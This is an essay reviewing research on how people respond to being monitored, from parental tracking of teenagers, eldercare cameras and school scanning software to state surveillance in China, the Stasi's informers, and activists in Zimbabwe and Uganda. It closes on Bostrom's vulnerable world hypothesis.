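How parents monitor adolescents seems to matter more than whether they do. *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control* followed 1,215 adolescents in eight countries from age 13 to 16. Those who felt overcontrolled later told their parents less, but parents' questions and rules had no such effect. On a measure of voluntary disclosure alone, questions predicted that adolescents would tell more. *“Snooping” as a Distinct Parental Monitoring Strategy* describes snooping, which means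 looking for information behind the adolescent's back, as a strong violation of what people expect of privacy, though it may uncover things that questions would not. According to *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing from early adolescence*, what teenagers volunteer is the best predictor of what their parents know, so a parent who is caught reading messages could easily end up knowing less.

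### What parents gain

Monitoring may well keep some teenagers out of trouble. *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?* (Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 780 US pupils. Those whose parents monitored them more in sixth grade used drugs and alcohol less in eighth grade. What the parents had learned accounted for only 15% of the link. Aks and colleagues suggest that a teenager who knows a parent could look up their location may stay away from certain places, even if the parent never checks.

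If they are right, the benefit is itself a form of reactivity, and a teenager who completely forgot about the tracker would lose it.

The evidence for this benefit is mixed. Aks and colleagues review another study, of 3,998 high-school students, in which the more closely monitored students used drugs and alcohol slightly more once the researchers held parents' knowledge constant. Aks and colleagues count this as an effect of monitoring that doesn't depend on parents' knowledge, but protective monitoring would reduce use, and the result looks more like worried parents reacting to a problem.

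Alexander, Freis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating longitudinal relationships between parental monitoring and substance use*, followed 670 US twins for two years. At the start, twins whose parents kept better track of them drank and used cannabis less (correlations of −0.24 to −0.29). If either caused the other, one would expect monitoring and substance use to change together over time, but they did not. The test is imperfect because the researchers measured monitoring by asking the twins how much their parents knew. Pooled studies that Alexander and colleagues cite show that programmes training parents to monitor more do reduce substance use by a small to moderate amount. These programmes also teach other things, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction comes from monitoring.

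### Older people at home

Monitoring can allow an older person living alone to stay at home instead of moving into care, and it can reassure relatives who live far away. In *How In-Home Technologies Mediate Caregiving Relationships in Later Life*, Huber, Shankar and colleagues studied how it affects these relationships by giving new technology to six widows aged 73 to 86 for six weeks. Two of them received only smartphones. The other four had video cameras, bed sensors that recorded how they slept, and a clock that lit up when their carer was near a matching clock in the carer's home. The carers were relatives or friends, and could watch the video live but not replay it. Each woman chose where her cameras went.

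The cameras did not replace visits and calls, which had been the main worry about such devices among older people in the team's earlier focus groups. Among the four women with cameras, contact with carers held steady for one and rose for the other three, though two of those three were back at their starting level by their last recorded week. One woman thought nothing had changed, except that her family now remarked on her reading. The extra contact may have come partly from having new gadgets to talk about.

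One carer said that the devices had made calling less necessary because they showed that the woman being cared for was at home and well. That carer left the study after three weeks. The woman had not noticed any drop in contact.

These women were monitored under nearly ideal conditions. They had volunteered, they were in good health and happy with their carers, and they knew that the researchers would remove the equipment after six weeks. They also lived in a retirement community with its own safety services, so they were not giving up privacy in order to stay at home. A woman whose children say she can keep her flat only if she accepts a camera has much less choice. She may agree and never complain, but her silence would be weak evidence that she had adapted, because she could lose the flat by complaining.

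People who are free to refuse monitoring often do. According to research that Huber and colleagues review, older people tend to turn down a device that might become useful in a year or two, possibly because they don't want to look as if they need help. Some people who live with monitoring feel safe and cared for, while others find it intrusive and constraining. The sensors can also work against the person they are meant to help, because the family may see a record of restless nights and fewer trips to the kitchen and decide it is time for a care home. Someone who understands this has a reason to hide a bad week from the system, which would make the system less useful for detecting bad weeks.

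### Software that scans pupils' accounts

Many US schools use software that scans what pupils write and search for on school accounts and devices, and alerts staff to signs of self-harm or violence. One provider, Bark, monitors the email, shared documents and web browsing of more than 5 million children, according to *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*. Such software monitors almost half of American schoolchildren for suicide risk, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024).

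Administrators say that the alerts help struggling pupils get care. Preventing even a few suicides would outweigh a great deal of unease, but nobody knows how many the software prevents. In 2021 the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, found no independent evidence that such systems could accurately identify pupils at risk (Herold, 2021, *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk*).

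False alarms are common, and some are unavoidable because few pupils are in crisis at any one time. Consider a hypothetical district where 50 of 10,000 pupils are in crisis. Software that detected 80% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would flag 40 pupils correctly and 199 wrongly, so about five in six alerts would be false. Some schools may have a higher share of false alerts. *Orwell's Classroom*, by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which campaigns against surveillance, quotes an administrator whose school tried Bark for self-harm alerts and found that every alert was false.

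A false alarm may lead to nothing worse for a pupil than an awkward talk with a counsellor. The consequences are more serious when the school uses the same software to enforce its rules. Parents and pupils support monitoring most when it is meant to stop pupils harming themselves or others, but *Hidden Harms* (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2022) reports that schools more commonly used it for other purposes, and that monitoring introduced for safety often leads to discipline.

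The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in hand* surveyed 1,030 high-school students, 806 teachers and 1,018 parents in the summer of 2025. Of the students, 87% said their school monitored what they did online, but only half of the parents knew of any monitoring at their child's school. Among teachers at schools with monitoring, 39% said it continued outside school hours and 29% said it extended to students' own devices. Some students had got into trouble or been contacted by the police because of the monitoring, and schools had revealed some students' sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent. These harms had not become more common since the previous school year.

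About nine in ten teachers have reported monitoring at their school in each of the organisation's surveys since 2022, yet students' and parents' comfort with it still lags behind its use. Familiarity alone has evidently not made everyone comfortable. Each survey has new respondents, so the results cannot show whether individual students relax over time. But if students learn from what happens to their classmates, a friend's suspension or a visit from a police officer would work against learned safety by teaching them that monitoring can lead to harm.

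The most worrying possibility is that pupils who need help stop looking for it. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project argues that school surveillance affects what pupils let themselves google even in their own rooms. This is plausible, given how Wikipedia readers seem to have reacted to the Snowden disclosures, but the claim comes from a campaign group and is not a measurement. The effect would also be hard for a school to detect, because a pupil who avoids searching for help with suicidal thoughts on a school laptop sets off no alert, just like a pupil who has recovered.

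### Consent, a known watcher and an off switch

Young people writing in the Nuffield Foundation's *The monitored generation* (2025) argue that consent separates helpful oversight from invasive surveillance. The US tracking survey gives this some support, since families functioned better when parents tracked openly than when they tracked covertly. But the families with open tracking were also better off, and parents who get on well with their children have less reason to hide the tracking.

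In *When should parents stop tracking their kids' location?*, Mostafavi describes a poll of 1,542 US parents, half of whom tracked the location of a child aged 18 to 25 at least occasionally. Nearly all of those who tracked said that their child knew, but fewer than half had given them a chance to decline. A quarter said that tracking sometimes made them more anxious than reassured. Sarah Clark, who co-directs the poll, suggests that worried parents find it hard to resist checking.

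Learned safety comes more easily when people know who is watching. A daughter who stays out late without getting a call from her mother learns that she can trust her mother with her location. If her mother calls every time, she learns to avoid being tracked by leaving her phone at a friend's house. Mutual tracking probably helps, since each person learns what it is like to track and be tracked. About half of the polled parents said that their adult child tracked them too. Huber and colleagues report that older people were much more willing to accept a lamp that signalled their presence when it worked in both directions. But a known watcher can also be harder to ignore than a stranger, because people care what their parents think and have to keep living with them.

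People who can switch surveillance off may be calm only because they have that option, which complicates the evidence on whether they adapt. Two of the four women with cameras had a screen that showed them exactly what their carer could see, with a "Me Time" setting that paused the transmission. This probably made the cameras easier to live with, though two people are too few to show whether it did. The Finnish owners could also turn their cameras off, and did so when they were at home.

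## Public support for state monitoring in China

Most Chinese citizens tell researchers that they approve of the cameras, phone tracking and blacklists that their government says protect them, even though they cannot opt out. If they mean it, China is the best evidence that a whole population can live comfortably under dense monitoring. But they may approve because they know little about how officials misuse the monitoring, or say they approve because they are afraid not to.

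### What the state monitors

Estimates of the number of surveillance cameras in China vary widely. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, gives 350 million for 2018, or one for every 4.1 people. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between security and convenience*, cite an estimate of just over 170 million for the same year. In the figures they use to compare countries, China has 14.4 cameras per 100 people, slightly fewer than the United States, which has 15.3.

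China stands out more for how easily the state can access the data. For *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) interviewed police in a southern Chinese city. Officers could get footage from residential compounds on request or through a city-wide system. They needed provincial approval for data from WeChat, a messaging app, but only city approval for phone location data, which had become their favourite tool.

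China's social credit system is a collection of separate schemes without a unified national framework, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*, a Stanford research brief. Many people outside China wrongly believe that the government gives every citizen a single score. By 2018, 43 cities were running pilots, each with its own practices. Most pilots pooled data from different agencies and did not watch people in real time. Cities put people on "redlists" for rewards or "blacklists" for penalties, and being blacklisted can keep people off trains or out of government jobs. At least ten local governments had rules for punishing petitioners and protesters. Companies also run their own schemes, of which Sesame Credit is the most popular.

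Few people in China seem to have noticed the government's social credit schemes. The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese citizens in 2018, according to Good Authority, a political science site. MERICS, a Berlin think tank, reports that 80% of them approved of social credit systems and over 80% used a commercial one. But only 11% of those living in a place with a government pilot knew they were part of it, so approval among the other 89% is weak evidence that people have adapted to state monitoring.

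### How many people approve

In a nationally representative survey of Chinese citizens in 2018, 82% supported video surveillance, 61% supported monitoring of email and the internet, and 53% supported collecting intelligence on everyone in the country.

Kostka and her co-authors compared attitudes to facial recognition in four countries. They surveyed 6,633 internet users in August and September 2019 and left out the 8% who had never heard of the technology.

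| Share of respondents who | China | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept facial recognition in general | 67% | 38% | 50% | 48% |
| oppose it in general | 9% | 31% | 22% | 25% |
| accept its use by government | 51% | 38% | 42% | 37% |

Support for facial recognition in general was 29 points higher in China than in Germany, but support for its use by government was only 13 points higher. Much of the Chinese support was therefore for uses such as unlocking one's own phone.

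According to Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?*, Kostka believes Chinese people accept facial recognition mainly because they are already used to it. Her survey supports this only in part. Chinese respondents who used facial recognition privately more often accepted it more, but they may have used it more because they liked it. Those who encountered it more often in public were not significantly more accepting, though they should have been if habituation to state cameras explained the result.

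Support also depends heavily on the kind of monitoring. In spring 2023 Chen and Zhan asked 2,133 mostly young internet users to rate four kinds from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). Cameras in public places averaged about 3.35 and cameras in residential areas 3.30. Tracking people's location through their phones averaged 2.7, and analysing what they did on their phones averaged 2.2, closer to opposition than support. Phone monitoring had evidently not become popular, although the authorities had been doing it since the mid-2010s.

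### Benefits and learned safety

Many people see benefits in being monitored. Three quarters of Kostka's respondents thought Chinese society had a trust problem and that social credit would be a good way to tackle it, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?*. For *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka held 50 interviews in ten Chinese localities in 2023. One interviewee said cameras helped the police catch thieves, and asked why ordinary people who had done nothing wrong would worry. Many said they had barely noticed the growing number of cameras or did not find it disturbing. They may have got used to the cameras or never have minded them.

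SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* finds that members of the Communist Party and others close to the state are less likely to support social credit. In Chen and Zhan's survey, party members were also less supportive of cameras. Chen and Zhan suggest that members understand the systems better, or worry that surveillance could expose their own sensitive activities. These findings count against learned safety as the explanation for public support, because it predicts that people who know the state well would be the most relaxed about monitoring.

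Learned safety also requires that people would hear about abuses if they happened. According to the first SCCEI brief, Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao read 646 reports on social credit from China's main state media and found that only 2.8% were negative. Only one sentence in all the reports concerned possible political repression. Someone who relies on such reports is unlikely to find out whether the system is safe.

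### What people do not know

To test whether support depends on this ignorance, the same three researchers ran an experiment in 2019 with 750 students at elite Chinese universities. Some students read how social credit maintains order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who caused an accident. Others read how the state can use it for repression, for example by punishing a citizen who criticised the government. A third group read about both uses, and a control group read about neither.

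Students' average support for state monitoring was 7.5 out of 10. Reading about repression lowered it by 12%, or about 0.9 points, and reading about social order did not raise it. The drop was larger among students who got their information only from state media. Even after students learned about the repressive uses, their average support remained well above the middle of the scale.

Chen and Zhan found something similar when they used real cases, telling some participants that the state collects data on everyone's daily activities and had used health codes to stop people from withdrawing their savings. Support fell by about 4% for public cameras and by 12 to 13% for the two kinds of phone monitoring. Most people's support for public cameras evidently does not depend on believing that officials never abuse surveillance.

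Public support may depend on people believing that the surveillance is meant for somebody else. In an experiment with 4,507 people in mid-2023, Guo and Kostka described a fictional character's daily life. In some versions the character learned that cameras in public places record everyone, and in others that the authorities were recording the character's own payments, travel and chats. Participants who imagined themselves in the character's place lost more of their positive feelings, such as happiness and security, when the surveillance was personal.

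All three experiments measured reactions to a short text within minutes. The effect could easily wear off, or it could grow if people kept hearing about abuses. The participants also weren't entirely ignorant beforehand. Most respondents to Kostka's 2018 survey assumed that the intelligence services could see their data anyway, yet they were hardly worried about misuse, which could reflect either trust or resignation.

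### Fear of answering frankly

In Guo and Kostka's experiment, learning about personal surveillance lowered people's opinion of it less than half as much when they were asked about their own lives as when they were asked about Xiao Zhang's. Respondents may have found reasons to excuse the surveillance they live under, or they may have hidden what they thought of it.

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without revealing which individuals hold it. Researchers show one random group three harmless statements and another group the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Xi Jinping". Everyone says only how many statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.6 on average and the second with 2.3, the difference of 0.7 means about 70% agree with the sensitive statement.

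When researchers used a list experiment in China in 2020, support for Xi was between 65 and 70%, compared with about 94% when they asked directly. Close to 40% indicated that fear of repression kept them from protesting, whereas under direct questioning only 8% of those unwilling to protest had given fear as the reason. Other list experiments found less concealment. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) confirmed that a majority trusts the central government, even though people exaggerate their trust. According to Guo and Kostka, estimates of this exaggeration range from 4 to 28%.

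These experiments were about the government and its leaders, so applying them to surveillance involves some guesswork. If people exaggerated their support for surveillance by 28 percentage points, true support in the 2018 national survey would be 54% for video surveillance and 25% for collecting intelligence on everyone. If they exaggerated by 4 points, it would be 78% and 49%. So a majority probably does support cameras but may not support collecting intelligence on everyone. Fear doesn't silence everybody, since many of Chen and Zhan's respondents said they opposed phone monitoring.

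Fear can also distort the apparent reasons for support. When asked directly, Chinese people who benefit from wider welfare programmes appear to trust local officials more. Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) found in *The shadow of social desirability bias* that this link disappears or even reverses in a list experiment. Surveys that link support for surveillance to trust in the government could have the same problem, because cautious respondents may exaggerate both.

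People with more to fear may also conceal more. In the 2020 surveys, members of ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say directly that they supported Xi, but the list experiments put their support about 20 points lower. National averages are therefore a poor guide to opinion in Xinjiang. Kostka and her co-authors mention that the authorities in this western region have used facial recognition to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. A Han resident of Shanghai may reasonably see a street camera as protection against theft, while a Uyghur in Xinjiang has reason to think it is there to track Uyghurs.

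### Calm people can still hold back

Surveillance may change people's behaviour even when they sincerely approve of it. Xu gave more than 500 students at two Chinese universities a scenario with digital surveillance, human informers, or no surveillance. Informers clearly reduced students' trust in other people and their belief that the regime was legitimate. Digital surveillance reduced trust only slightly and had no statistically significant effect on perceived legitimacy. But both kinds made students less willing to express political views or protest, and less likely to expect others to join in.

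Xu argues that people mind digital surveillance less than surveillance by humans because they do not sense another person's presence. If so, digital surveillance avoids some of the damage that informers did to trust in East Germany, but people may also have less reason to resist it. The experiment measured what students intended to do after reading about surveillance, so it cannot show whether the deterrent effect fades over the years.

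Xu also studied a real event, the August 2015 explosions at the port of Tianjin, which killed 173 people and were followed by a tenfold increase in online surveillance and censorship in China. A national survey of nearly 11,000 people was already under way. Those interviewed just after the explosions were less confident about free speech and petitioning the government than those interviewed just before, but they trusted other people as much. The disaster itself could have shaken their confidence in the government, as Xu accepts when explaining a simultaneous fall in the government's legitimacy. However, people also felt less secure about speaking out in provinces where the state had more capacity for digital surveillance.

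### The health codes

The pandemic provides a rare case of mass monitoring that began, became routine and ended. From early 2020, people in China used phone apps that showed whether they counted as a health risk. A green code let them move around, while a red one could keep them at home. A separate "itinerary code" used phone signals to show whether they had been near an outbreak. By July 2022, residents of most big cities were used to showing these codes before entering public buildings, according to *China's COVID Apps* (Zhong, 2022).

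That summer, the public learned that officials had used the codes against protesters. Several rural banks in Henan province had stopped letting customers withdraw money, and hundreds of depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand answers. The state-run China Daily reported in *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* that officials there turned the health codes of 1,317 bank customers red. Only 446 of them were in Zhengzhou, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, so health can hardly have been the reason. The authorities punished five officials, but depositors' codes were still turning red the next month.

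In November 2022, large protests broke out against the government's strict Covid controls. Guo and Kostka describe how people had mostly complied during the lockdowns until fatigue gave way to anger. A study of compliance alone would have missed how much they had come to resent the restrictions. The following month, the government shut down the itinerary code after 34 months, according to Caixin's *China Unplugs Travel Tracking System as Covid Curbs Ease* (2022).

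"Goodbye itinerary code, I hope to never see you again," wrote one user of the social network Weibo, quoted by Rappler, a Philippine news site. Such posts don't show how many people felt the same, and the protesters were angry about lockdowns as well as tracking. But Chen and Zhan's survey a few months later, which used the itinerary code as its example of location tracking, suggests that the relief was not unusual. Location tracking received an average rating of 2.7, barely above the midpoint of 2.5, even though people had used the code for almost three years.

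When the itinerary code app was shut down, the four telecoms companies promised to delete its records. Cai reports in *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code* that Guangdong province said it had deleted the data from its own health code, but that some other regions planned to keep theirs for "digital governance". The end of the codes removed a daily reminder of location tracking, but the police could still follow someone's phone without either app by getting its location from the telecoms companies with the city's permission.

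## Surveillance used to repress in East Germany, Zimbabwe and Uganda

Officials in Henan used a health system against people who wanted their savings back. In East Germany, Zimbabwe and Uganda, the authorities watched critics to control them. These cases show what surveillance can do when its operator has no benevolent aim or has lost it. Because the East German system collapsed more than three decades ago, researchers can also check whether the harm ended with it.

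### The Stasi and its informers

East Germany set up its Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, in 1950. It claimed to protect the constitution from "agents, saboteurs, and diversionists". *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that in the 1980s the Stasi had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, and that the informers made up 0.84% of the population. Informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The Stasi chose them, generally turned volunteers away, and rarely forced anyone to inform.

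The Stasi preferred quiet methods to arrests. It could keep a suspected dissident out of university, block a promotion, or ruin a reputation with partly true rumours. Relatives often got into trouble too. One account compares the Stasi's presence to a "scratching T-shirt", which suggests that people kept noticing it.

### Comparing neighbouring counties

Historians have long held that the informers destroyed trust. Lichter and colleagues measured the damage by comparing counties. On average, 0.38% of a county's residents were active informers, but the share ranged from 0.12% to 1.03%. The standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, was 0.14 percentage points, or about one extra informer for every 700 residents.

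A simple comparison of counties would be misleading, because the Stasi did not place informers at random. It may have recruited more of them where the opposition was strong or the factories were important. In the raw data, people from counties with more informers trusted strangers slightly more.

The researchers therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The central government made nearly all policy, but each district's Stasi office decided for itself how to watch its territory. Two neighbouring counties could have similar laws, industries and histories but different numbers of informers. In simplified form, the equation is:

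outcome = β × informer density + level shared by the two neighbours + controls + error

β is the effect of informers. The shared level removes whatever the two counties have in common, and the controls include age, gender, local industry and voting in 1933.

A county may still have had more informers than its neighbour for reasons specific to that county. Informer density differed by an average of 0.149 percentage points between neighbouring counties in different districts, but it also differed by 0.121 points between neighbours in the same district. Lichter and colleagues therefore added an instrumental variable, which is a variable that can affect the outcome only by shifting the suspected cause. They used the average informer density in the rest of the county's district, since this reflects how zealous the district office was rather than conditions in the county itself.

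As an example with invented inputs, suppose that when the rest of the district has more informers, a county typically has 0.10 percentage points more informers than its neighbour, and its residents' trust is 0.07 standard deviations lower. If the district's zeal for surveillance affects trust only through the number of informers in the county, then a 0.10-point increase in informers lowers trust by 0.07 standard deviations. A 0.14-point increase lowers it by about 0.10, which matches the researchers' estimate.

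### What lasted after 1990

Lichter and colleagues used a household survey that has covered East Germans since June 1990. They classified people by where they had lived in 1989 and followed them even if they moved. The table shows the estimated effect of raising informer density by one standard deviation.

| Outcome | Years measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 2003, 2008 | −0.10 standard deviations |
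| Cooperative behaviour | 2005, 2010 | −0.18 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | 2005, 2009 | −4.5 percentage points |
| Political interest | 1990–2010 | −0.26 standard deviations |
| Monthly income of those in work | 1991–2010 | −€84, or about 5% |
| Share of time unemployed | 1991–2010 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1990–2010 | −1.6 percentage points |

The effect on trust is small for any one person. If trust follows a bell curve, a random person from the more heavily watched county would be less trusting than a random person from the other county about 53% of the time. But one extra informer per 700 residents is also a small difference, and the effect was still there 13 to 18 years after reunification.

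People from more heavily watched counties also had 0.28 fewer years of education, which could explain about half of the income loss. The Stasi kept some people out of university, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the effect was, if anything, strongest among people born between 1960 and 1973, who had the best chance to catch up on their education after 1990. Lichter and colleagues suggest that people who trust others less also invest less in education. If so, some of the damage came from choices people made after the Stasi had gone.

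Political interest was already lower in 1990–92, while the effects on income and unemployment became clear by the mid-1990s. All these effects stayed fairly stable until the early 2000s and then seem to have shrunk. They were also smaller for people born from 1974 onwards, who had spent only part of their childhood under the Stasi, so much of the recovery may come from younger people replacing older ones. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026), a theoretical paper that cites the Stasi research, presents a model in which a society can rebuild independence only as fast as its members get opportunities to change their ways. That would rule out a quick recovery after surveillance ends, though a model cannot show that this is why the effects lasted in East Germany.

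### How well the estimates hold up

The border comparison assumes that neighbouring counties would have been alike without the Stasi. Lichter and colleagues found no significant differences between them in population, industry or the strength of the 1953 uprising. Informer density also did not predict earlier differences between the same places, such as in voter turnout or unemployment in the 1920s and 1930s. But this check is imprecise. The 95% interval for earlier unemployment runs from roughly −0.3 to +0.6 standard deviations, so there could have been large differences before the Stasi existed.

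The instrument would also fail if districts with zealous Stasi offices differed in some other way that affected the outcomes. This is less likely because districts had no power to make laws. But the analysis covers only 14 districts, and the self-employment result is no longer statistically significant under stricter tests that account for that small number.

Another assumption is that residents could tell whether they lived among many informers or few. *Big Brother Watches You (Even When He’s Dead)* (D’Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber, 2022) provides evidence that they could. In a 2018 survey, people from more heavily watched counties were more likely to say that someone had denounced them to the Stasi, and to have read their own file.

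D'Acunto and colleagues used the same long-running survey and a similar border comparison, without the instrument. They concluded that surveillance had made people conform for decades. People from more heavily watched counties described themselves as less impulsive and less inquisitive, though the second finding is less certain. They were also more worried about immigration and less likely to take out loans or be vegetarian. The researchers count all of these as conformity, a label so broad it could fit many different results.

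D'Acunto and colleagues found no effect on trust, income or higher education. Lichter and colleagues had already found lower trust and income before they added the instrument, so the instrument does not explain the disagreement. D'Acunto and colleagues looked only at heads of household, included later years and measured the income of whole households. Their estimate for trust is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, nearly as large as the effect Lichter and colleagues found.

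The studies' findings conflict on some questions. Lichter and colleagues found weak signs that surveillance pushed people towards the political extremes, whereas D'Acunto and colleagues found fewer people with extreme views. The results on migration are even less consistent. *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2015), an earlier version of the first study, reported that heavily watched counties lost more of their population. The 2019 version found no significant effect on whether people moved away, and D'Acunto and colleagues found that heavily watched counties lost fewer people.

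The size of the political effect is uncertain too. According to IZA's *The Long Shadow of Stasi Spying*, the 2015 version implied that abolishing all spying would have raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. The later estimate for voting intentions would imply an increase of almost 13 percentage points. Intentions are not the same as turnout, but the gap is very large. Lower political participation is still one of the better-supported effects, because Lichter and colleagues found it in both the survey and official turnout figures from 1990 and 2009.

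The claim that the Stasi could explain up to about half of the income gap between East and West Germany is speculative. It assumes that adding informers has the same effect in a county with none as in a county that already has many, but informers made up at least 0.12% of the population in every county.

The evidence on personality and innovation is thin. Of the five broad personality traits that Lichter and colleagues tested, only agreeableness was significantly lower in heavily watched counties, and the survey's measure of agreeableness includes trust. Willingness to take risks did not change. The 2015 version of their paper reported fewer patents per person in those counties, but patents are not among the main outcomes of the 2019 version.

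Hünermund and Hipp (2024), in *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall*, traced more than 25,000 East German inventors. Those from communities that strongly supported the ruling party were less likely to keep patenting after 1990. Hünermund and Hipp argue that fear of surveillance had taught people to rely on family and close friends, which left them with fewer acquaintances to learn from. That is plausible, but they measured party support, not the number of informers.

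### Activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda

The East German estimates show how much people changed but not what it was like to live under suspicion. Stevens, Fussey and colleagues (2023), in *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'*, interviewed 11 targets of state surveillance and one state security agent in Zimbabwe. Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023), in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, report on 44 interviews, 32 in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. Both papers quote several of the same remarks from Zimbabweans, so they appear to use the same 12 interviews and should not count as independent evidence.

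Self-censorship was one of the clearest themes. One Zimbabwean repeatedly wrote posts and deleted them, and artists turned down well-paid work because they feared being labelled enemies of the state. A Ugandan who used to criticise the government directly on television now had to "talk in parables", partly because station owners were also afraid.

Interviewees also stopped trusting the people around them. One woman discovered that her partner was an agent when she saw him at a demonstration. Another activist learned that three or four colleagues had been offered money for information, and became afraid to leave a cup of coffee in the office kitchen in case someone poisoned it.

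This made it harder to organise. Activists who once planned large demonstrations held small ones with trusted friends instead. After one activist's abduction, partners kept their distance and fewer people commented on the group's posts. A movement that admits only people its members already trust will struggle to attract mass support, even if no member gives up.

Some people carried on despite the surveillance. One Zimbabwean said that about a third of what they tweeted came from people in civil society, government and business who were afraid to say it themselves. Stevens and colleagues call this "brokering", in which well-known activists draw surveillance onto themselves to shield more vulnerable people. Brokering comes closest to growing bolder under surveillance, but it depends on many others staying silent. They also cite research on British activists targeted by undercover police. Its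 author prefers "derailing" to "chilling" because the activists changed course without stopping.

Stevens and colleagues chose interviewees who had been targets of surveillance, or strongly suspected it, so the interviews provide little evidence of how ordinary citizens respond. They probably also missed the people surveillance affected most, since several of those they approached declined or never replied. The researchers did not follow anyone over time. The interviewees mostly describe caution that has become routine, such as changing phone numbers and vetting whoever attends a meeting. They had adapted by learning how to live with surveillance, but it still bothered them.

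### Watching, punishment and betrayal

In all three countries, surveillance came with punishment and with informers whom people knew, so the harm should not be attributed to being watched alone.

In Zimbabwe, where critics risk abduction and torture, interviewees said that people kept quiet to protect themselves and their families. The state also demonstrates what it can do. In 2007 it secretly filmed the bedroom of Pius Ncube, a Catholic archbishop who criticised the government, and the footage was shown on prime-time news. He resigned and stopped commenting on politics. People who fall silent after seeing this are responding to a threat, which getting used to cameras would not remove.

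For East Germany, Lichter and colleagues tried to separate the effects of surveillance from those of punishment by controlling for political arrests, and their estimates barely changed. But the Stasi usually punished people by blocking their careers and ruining their reputations, which arrest records do not capture. Districts also differed in their use of other surveillance methods. Magdeburg, for example, had 8% of the population but 17% of the tapped telephone conversations. The estimates therefore probably measure the effect of everything that came with a dense network of informers.

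Covert harassment alone can be very damaging. *Specific challenges of researching stress in the context of quiet political repression* describes how the Stasi tried to cause crises in its targets' lives and undermine their self-worth. It cites studies that link this treatment to lasting damage to mental and physical health, comparable to that from political imprisonment. The Stasi did far more to these victims than watch them, so their illnesses are weak evidence about the effects of cameras alone.

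The effect of discovering a betrayal is harder to isolate. Since 1992, former East Germans have been able to read their Stasi files, and some may have lost trust only after doing so. Lichter and colleagues argue against this explanation because turnout was already lower in 1990. That is good evidence that political withdrawal began before the files were opened, but they first measured trust in strangers in 2003, when people had been able to read their files for more than a decade.

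The effect of being watched is easier to see where punishment is milder. Murray and colleagues cite research on British protests against fracking (a method of extracting gas) at which police wore cameras. One interviewee said some local people felt strongly about the issue but were too scared to get involved. They had much less to fear than activists in Zimbabwe, though they may still have worried about getting into trouble with the police.

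### If machines did the watching

Lichter and colleagues accept that their findings on trust between people matter less for electronic surveillance, which doesn't need a friend or partner to act as a spy, but they think trust in institutions could still suffer. Xu's experiment with Chinese students fits this, since digital surveillance hardly reduced the students' trust in other people but still made them less willing to protest.

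Organising would probably remain difficult. One Ugandan activist said people could not organise by phone because they assumed the network was infiltrated. Even members of a group who trusted one another completely might be afraid to plan a demonstration within range of a microphone.

*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that constant surveillance also makes people less creative by weakening their intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in a task for its own sake. This effect would not require betrayal or a human watcher, but the argument rests mainly on general research into creativity. The mixed evidence from East Germany does little to confirm it.

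People would still fear punishment as long as the operator could act on what the machines recorded, and machines could make them fear it for much smaller offences. One Zimbabwean interviewee's uncle was arrested for sharing a mock prayer about the president in a WhatsApp group. He would never have shared it in a pub, but he thought he was among friends. The authorities found out only because someone in the group reported him, whereas software that read every message would not need an informer.

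## Proposals to monitor everyone in order to prevent catastrophe

Philosophers have discussed monitoring everyone to stop a few people from killing millions, rather than to protect a regime as the Stasi did. The best-known discussion is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and a technology cannot be uninvented. He thinks people were lucky that nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large industrial effort can produce. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any clever student could have destroyed a city.

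According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

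### People who cannot be deterred

Surveillance matters most when a technology lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. It would not help against every black ball. If a new weapon rewarded whichever country struck first, the danger would come from governments, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance could just as easily make that danger worse.

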